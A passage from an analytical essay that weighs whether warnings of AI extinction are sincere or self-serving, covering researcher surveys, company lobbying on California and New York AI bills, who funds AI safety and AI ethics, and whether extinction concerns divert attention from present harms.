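Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms that all the respondents had published at leading AI conferences or journals. According to Alexander, most were academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

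The previous survey gave similar results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the resulting headlines, which reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out that the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

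Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%.

Researchers who think the whole subject is silly might have refused to take part. A small informal poll suggested that people who declined because of their opinions might be 10% of those who didn't respond. AI Impacts had written to about 20,000 people, so that would be roughly 1,700. Suppose all of them would have put the risk at zero, and the other 18,300 thought like the people who answered. Half of the 20,000 is 10,000, so the median for the whole group would have 8,300 of the 18,300 below it:

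(10,000 − 1,700) ÷ 18,300 ≈ 45%

The new median would be the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. When it made a similar check for people who dropped out, the figure at that percentile was still 5%, so a boycott of that size would hardly have changed the result. AI Impacts is defending its own work, and donors worried about AI risk have paid for much of that work, but anyone can check this reasoning.

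A team at University College London got very different results by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype and the roughly 11% who named malicious use. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the response rate at 4%.

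The two results are compatible. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe one day and still worry more about fraud next year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%.

Neither large survey suggests that working in industry makes researchers more worried. The London team found the same 3% in universities and companies, and AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both. But "industry" covers far more than the few companies at the frontier. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them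 were more sceptical than the frontier researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

Alexander is right that the worry extends well beyond people with shares to sell, and it may be growing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic than Hubinger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

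But "just as concerned" is too strong. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% for the next decade alone, while the 2023 survey found medians of 5% or 10% for a century or with no time limit. Alexander also says that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was not affiliated with a major AI company, but mentions that Hinton left Google in 2023 to give his warnings.

### Does fear sell AI?

One form of the charge that warnings are advertising can apply even if the companies are sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely answer some emails. He thinks investors in such expensive companies need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology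 in history.

His argument needs evidence about buyers, and the available evidence is mixed. Tully, Longoni and Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. That supports the idea that awe helps sell AI. But Cicek, Gursoy and Lu found in 2024 that people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned AI, because they trusted it less. Neither team tested an extinction warning, which might inspire both awe and distrust. Researchers could test one by showing several groups of business customers the same product and giving only some groups the warning.

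Serazio's own research raises a difficulty. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he mentions include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisers seem to prefer reassuring people.

Marcus makes the most direct claim that warnings attract investors, writing that every time the doomers scream, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". However, better models would produce both more warnings and more investment, so the two would rise together even if investors ignored the warnings. Investors also spend freely on companies that don't issue warnings. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has often dismissed talk of doom, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. Warnings may still help some firms raise money, but investors don't seem to need them.

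A company about to go public has another reason to mention danger. American securities law requires it to tell investors about material risks, and shareholders can sue if it hides them.

A sales department would not want the public response that Coxon received. Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. Many lawmakers called for regulation. This supports Alexander's point that a marketing plot would be foolish. But companies sometimes make foolish plans, and they can also benefit from a warning that nobody planned as marketing.

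### What the companies did about regulation

According to the theory of regulatory capture, companies benefit from fear of AI through its effect on politics. A 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful firms can exploit them for economic or political advantage. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence makes AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few hands.

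The theory looked strong in May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, because established firms can afford licences more easily than newcomers. He also said that the rules should not burden small companies, but a company risks very little by asking for regulation in general. How companies responded to actual bills is a better test.

California's SB 1047, in 2024, was the most demanding of the main state bills. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they would have been liable if their carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, including the removal of most pre-harm enforcement, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably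 outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

Most of the largest AI developers opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they wanted safety law to keep out small competitors. Opponents argued that the bill would hurt start-ups, which often build on models that larger firms give away, but its direct duties fell on the largest developers. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with what he had asked for two years earlier.

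California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistle-blowers. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead, and trade associations for large technology firms opposed the bill. Anthropic endorsed it and said it would formalise practices that Anthropic and others already followed. The company therefore gave up little by supporting the bill, and gained a rule that would bind less careful rivals. That fits a mild form of regulatory capture, although the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small competitors.

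New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After industry lobbying, the governor signed a version with a maximum of $1 million. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final law.

Companies usually warn about the danger, oppose strict rules and accept light ones. This counts against the idea that they want heavy regulation to keep competitors out. It fits much better with Gebru's version of the charge, which is that they want to regulate themselves. But the companies differ, and Anthropic has supported more binding rules than its main rivals have.

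Political spending shows the same division. In August 2025, Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta created four committees of its own to fight state regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

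David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His phrase closely resembles Gebru's, but she wants governments to hold companies liable, while he wanted fewer rules for them.

### Slowing down together

Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he urged AI companies to coordinate and slow their progress. In a hostile reply, *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) says that there is no evidence AI will destroy humanity, and that one could just as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its model weights. Publishing them would destroy much of the company's advantage, but if the danger is real, it would also give the model to anyone who wanted to misuse it, so a sincere person could oppose it as strongly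 as a selfish one.

An agreement among the companies to slow down could be profitable, because it would reduce the enormous sums each spends to keep up with the others and leave the current leaders in front. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

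The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, and executives can give similar speeches without having agreed to anything. But the conflict of interest it describes is real. People who want a slowdown for safety would do well to ask governments to set its terms and to include companies that are trying to catch up. In a poll by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

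A company could show its sincerity more convincingly by slowing down alone, since it would lose customers by doing so. Anthropic did hold Mythos back from general release for about two months, a real but brief sacrifice. In February 2026 it also dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. It justifies continuing with the familiar argument that less careful rivals would press ahead if it stopped.

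Seymour sums this up by saying that the risk is the justification. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the danger seriously but reaches much the same conclusion. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) answers another essay by Alexander, which argued against quitting a frontier company to raise the alarm. Alexander wanted to keep open a plan in which the good companies develop dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when others are about to catch up. Buterin writes that this plan is very different in tone from openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, but that in practice the two are "basically the exact same thing".

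Buterin's version of the charge has the most evidence behind it. It doesn't require anybody to lie, and it fits the companies' record of issuing warnings, continuing to build and asking others to slow down with them. It is also the hardest version to hold against them with confidence, because the argument about less careful rivals could be right. Critics would have to show that a careful company makes the race faster or no safer, and defenders would have to show that it has used its lead to reduce the danger.

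Many people who fear extinction have lost patience with that defence. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, published another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's rival AI company, so he may also have a conflict of interest. Even so, the statement appeared as Anthropic was preparing to go public, which makes it hard to describe AI safety as publicity for the company.

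### Who pays for the argument

Critics are right that AI safety has rich backers. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Marcus guesses that the people he calls doomers have received close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. That is plausible, because in 2021 Buterin alone gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

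Some of the backers also have ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. These donors could profit from a company whose dangers they paid others to study. But they funded safety research long before Anthropic existed, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a halt that would hurt their investment.

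The companies employ many safety researchers, who see unreleased models that outsiders can't study. But their employers control what they can publish, which gives these researchers a motive to play down problems with the companies' products. That is the opposite of what would be expected if the charge of hype were true.

AI ethics has also depended on money from the technology industry, and not only for the first FAccT conference. In 2020 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer scientists at four leading universities, more than half of the small group who had published on ethics had received funding from large technology companies. Gebru started DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations that included Ford and MacArthur. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a programme that will spend $500 million over five years to give the public more say over the technology.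 That is about $100 million a year, so the common view that safety research is far better funded than ethics may soon be out of date, though not all of the money will go to AI ethics.

Foundation money also affects which questions researchers ask. A foundation that cares about inequality will pay for studies of discrimination, and a donor who fears human extinction will pay for studies of deceptive models. Both can influence how much the public hears about each subject without telling researchers what to conclude.

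Since Coxon's resignation, people close to the AI industry have also put much effort into attacking AI safety. Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the accounts belonged to or were linked to Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and the White House. Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

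Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and he concedes that AI safety has many well-funded groups of its own. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his figures can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. Some of the busiest critics, including a few on the left, had no known ties to the industry, and people can post the same complaint in the same week without coordinating.

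Start-up investors and companies that give their models away have good reason to fear safety laws, and they have spent heavily to discredit the people asking for them. This backlash is hard to explain if extinction warnings serve the whole AI industry. A company that markets itself as careful may benefit from the warnings, so critics need to say which company they mean.

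## Does concern about extinction come at the cost of present harms?

Many of the people who attacked AI safety after Coxon's resignation want fewer rules of any kind for AI. Researchers in AI ethics object instead that even sincere warnings about extinction draw attention, money and laws away from people whom AI already harms. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, said in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.

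Attention is limited, but an article about extinction doesn't necessarily draw it away from present harms, because the reader might otherwise have read about football. Warnings about extinction may also affect newspaper readers, foundations and parliaments differently.

Companies can also benefit from this complaint. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. Meta has since set up political committees to fight state AI laws.

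### What headlines do to opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

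Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
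| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently reduce their other worries. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

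The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June with more people, the rating rose slightly. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

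The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect a reader, but much weaker evidence about budgets and laws, because a participant can rate every danger highly while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction headlines before the experiments began, so the comparison can't show what opinion would have been without them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling the question for funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can keep documented harms out of view.

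### Attention and money since 2023

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the open letters of spring 2023, when attention to present harms should have fallen if extinction warnings crowd it out. The Ford Foundation raised its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League from about $114,000 a year ($570,000 over five years, granted in 2021) to $443,000 a year ($1.33 million over three years, granted in August 2023). Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's existing harms.

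These figures rule out a collapse in support for AI ethics, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, and money for ethics might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have planned some of the August money before the letters appeared.

Newspapers also continued to cover present harms. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3% dealt with social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% with malicious use and 20.2% with discrimination or toxic content. A category covering both loss of control and ordinary malfunctions accounted for 20.0%. The sample excludes paywalled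 articles.

Coverage of "bias" doesn't always help the people AI ethics researchers have in mind. Right-leaning American outlets raised discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning ones, but the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives.

State politicians hardly discussed extinction. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) reviewed reports from 2020 to 2025 by the 18 American state committees that had published on AI. Of these reports, 61% mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and only 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None raised the danger of AI pursuing its own goals, though 48% of the research documents used for comparison did.

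The committees were much more interested in AI's benefits. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully the committees discussed each subject. For government services, the benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 and the risks scored 21. For farming, the committees mentioned no risks. In these reports, present harms competed for attention with hopes of growth and efficiency.

### The British institute changes its name

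Britain is a better example for the critics. Its government announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. The summit had a limited number of sessions, so the attention to existential risk did leave less time for present harms.

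The new institute had some responsibility for present harms. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked it to look at how AI could reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services, as Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). The institute also invited grant applications on such subjects.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with the harms the institute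 would no longer work on.

Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the institute's work did not centre on bias and that his department handled the subject elsewhere. He pointed to its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. Kyle may have been right about the institute's main work, but his statement doesn't explain why Sunak's instructions no longer applied.

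Kyle removed the word "safety" as well as the work on bias, so safety advocates had little obvious reason to want the change. He justified it by citing national security, crime and economic growth. Meyer thought Britain was falling into line with the Trump administration. That week, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

The change also didn't simply shift attention from present harms to future ones. Kyle created a team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which is a present harm. He also kept the study of dangers from "the models themselves", although Meyer had reported that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok.

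Safety advocates may still bear some indirect responsibility. The institute grew out of alarm about advanced AI, so work on bias was a minor part of it from the start, which made that work easy to cut. But without that alarm, the government probably wouldn't have created the institute or started its work on bias.

### Discrimination laws and frontier laws

In the United States, efforts to address the two concerns have often advanced and suffered setbacks together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and also addressed bias, fraud and job losses. Buolamwini, who had worried that month about legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. In 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that his administration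 had backed. The ban would have threatened laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

AI ethics suffered its clearest recent loss in May 2026, when Colorado legislators replaced the state's law against algorithmic discrimination before it had taken effect. They had passed the law in 2024 to cover AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), they removed the duty to take care to avoid discrimination, along with requirements to assess a system's impact and report to the attorney general. People will still have a right to be told about automated decisions and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider them. But CFO Dive noted that the new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination.

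The pressure came mainly from people worried about business. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with reservations, and state officials feared its effects on innovation. Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case. Even the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". In July the Trump administration named the Colorado law in a proposal aimed at state AI rules, although the state had already repealed it, Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

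Musk's part in this is awkward for AI safety. He has warned about extinction for years, paid for early safety research and supported SB 1047, yet his company xAI helped defeat a law against discrimination. But xAI argued that the law was vague and violated free speech and equal protection, and none of these arguments depends on extinction being more important than present harms.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks from the most capable models. They would not help a woman wrongly rejected by hiring software, but neither act replaced a law that would help her. California's rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. In Illinois, a law on AI in employment has been in force since January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker.

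In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Signing SB 53 may have made it easier for him to look tough on AI while rejecting that bill. To show a trade-off, a critic would need evidence that he would have signed the workers' bill if SB 53 had not existed.

The charge of distraction is just as hard to prove in Europe. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, suggests in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that the pause letter may have had an aim other than a pause. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and negotiating the European Union's AI Act. If the letter was meant to divert them, it failed, because the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules for AI used in hiring and credit decisions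 and added duties for the most capable general models.

Some measures serve both aims. An essay in TIME argues that independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition, could also identify systems that undermine human control. Other measures serve one aim but harm the other, even when there is enough money for both. For example, to find one user who is planning a biological attack, a company may have to scan the private conversations of millions of other people.

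### When there is only one grant

A foundation with one grant left, or a student choosing a thesis, has to put one problem first. One way to choose is to estimate how much harm each project would prevent:

expected deaths prevented = probability of the harm × number of people it would kill × share the project would prevent

Suppose one applicant wants to audit the AI systems that hospitals use to decide which patients to treat first. Without audits, faulty systems are certain to cause 1,000 deaths over the next decade, and audits would prevent 20% of them. The expected benefit is 1 × 1,000 × 0.2, or 200 deaths prevented.

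Another applicant wants to study how people could keep control of advanced AI. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and the research would remove one-millionth of that risk. The research would then prevent 0.02 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 160 expected deaths, so the foundation should pay for the audits. If the chance is 3%, that number rises to 240, and the foundation should pay for the research instead.

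The two projects are equal at 2.5%. Published estimates fall on both sides of that figure:

| Chance of catastrophe | Source of the figure | Expected deaths the research prevents | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament | 30 | Audits |
| 2% | Example above | 160 | Audits |
| 3% | Median expert in the 2022 tournament | 240 | Research |
| 5% | Median AI researcher in the 2023 survey | 400 | Research |

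The comparison is rough, because the survey's question covered more than extinction.

The share of the risk that the research would remove is even more uncertain than the probability. If the research removed only one ten-millionth of the risk, it would prevent 40 expected deaths even at a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the audits would be a much better choice. If it removed one hundred-thousandth, it would prevent 304 even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the research would be the better choice. People often argue about the probability of extinction, but a foundation also needs to know how much its money would reduce that probability, and nobody has a good way to measure the reduction.

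### Objections to the sum

Many people in AI ethics would reject the calculation because the probabilities are poorly grounded. Researchers could establish the 20% figure by auditing some hospitals and comparing them with others. They have no similar way to establish the chance of extinction, and almost any guess can look important when multiplied by 8 billion.

Critics also doubt that a rogue AI should be the main worry. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that any harm a rogue AI might cause is far more likely to come from a person using AI negligently or maliciously, and to come much sooner. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 AlgorithmWatch position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, takes long-term risks seriously but warns that extreme positions on both sides undermine effective regulation.

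Safety researchers can reply that a foundation still has to decide what to fund, even if it refuses to estimate a probability. If it rejects the control research, it acts as if the expected benefit were small. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of doomsday, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it.

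That is a good argument for investigating extinction risk, but a weaker one for spending most of the money on it. A foundation that can't tell whether the chance is 0.38% or 5% could first pay for cheap studies that might narrow the range. If it has several grants to give, it could also support both kinds of work, because the first grants in a neglected field usually achieve more than later ones.

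A second objection is that adding up deaths ignores who dies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for an approach to existential risk that amounts to "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It asks whose livelihoods these countries fear for, and cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that has already happened.

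But extinction would kill people in Kenya too, and in smaller disasters the poor usually suffer most. If the foundation counted every poor person's death twice, the control research would score higher as well as the audits, because most of the world's 8 billion people are not rich. To favour the audits, the foundation would have to give the patients extra weight on the grounds that somebody is treating them unjustly. If it counted their deaths twice for that reason, the audits would score 400, and the research would need a 5% chance of catastrophe to match them.

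Some critics would object to weighing injustice against other harms at all. When Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused people of fraud, the state owed them redress, even if the money would have saved more lives elsewhere. People wronged by a government or company have a claim on it that doesn't depend on how many others it could help.

This is a strong reason for Michigan to pay, but it doesn't settle what a foundation that has wronged nobody should do. Safety researchers can also appeal to justice, because exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent arguably wrongs them even if the disaster never happens. If Coxon is right that the companies are gambling with other people's lives, people alive today already have a complaint against the companies.

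Longtermists object that the calculation includes too few people, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If ten people would live in the future for every person alive now, the number affected would rise from 8 billion to 88 billion. The research would then be the better grant at any probability above about 0.23%, a threshold that even the superforecasters' estimate exceeds.

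Critics can answer that people who never exist don't lose anything, and that nobody knows how many there would have been. Whether these objections matter depends on the probability. At 3%, the foundation should choose the research even if it cares only about people alive today, but at 0.38% it should do so only if it also counts future people.

### If the fields agreed about capabilities

If people in both fields agreed on what AI can do now and will be able to do in ten years, the open dispute would probably shrink, although they could still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

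An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could also agree on the probability of catastrophe and still choose different grants. If both put it at 3%, the research would prevent 240 expected deaths and the audits 200. The safety researcher might count all deaths equally and choose the research. The ethics researcher might give double weight to the victims of an injustice and choose the audits.

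Koçak and colleagues compared Lex Fridman's interviews with Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expected AI to eliminate jobs. The two men disagreed about whether the gains would spread, and about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms. Better forecasts might settle the first disagreement but not the second.

The two fields might also disagree about how much evidence is enough to act on, even when they accept the same evidence. An ethics researcher who has seen companies dismiss well-documented complaints may want those victims to take priority over people who might suffer later. A safety researcher may think it is a mistake to wait for victims when the first disaster could cause human extinction.

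AI ethics and AI safety may differ most over what would count as success. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe DAIR's aims as restorative and reparative. DAIR wants to redistribute power and let marginalised communities shape technology. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed the company that owned it would solve the technical problem of control, but in DAIR's view it would give even more power to the kind of company DAIR was founded to resist.
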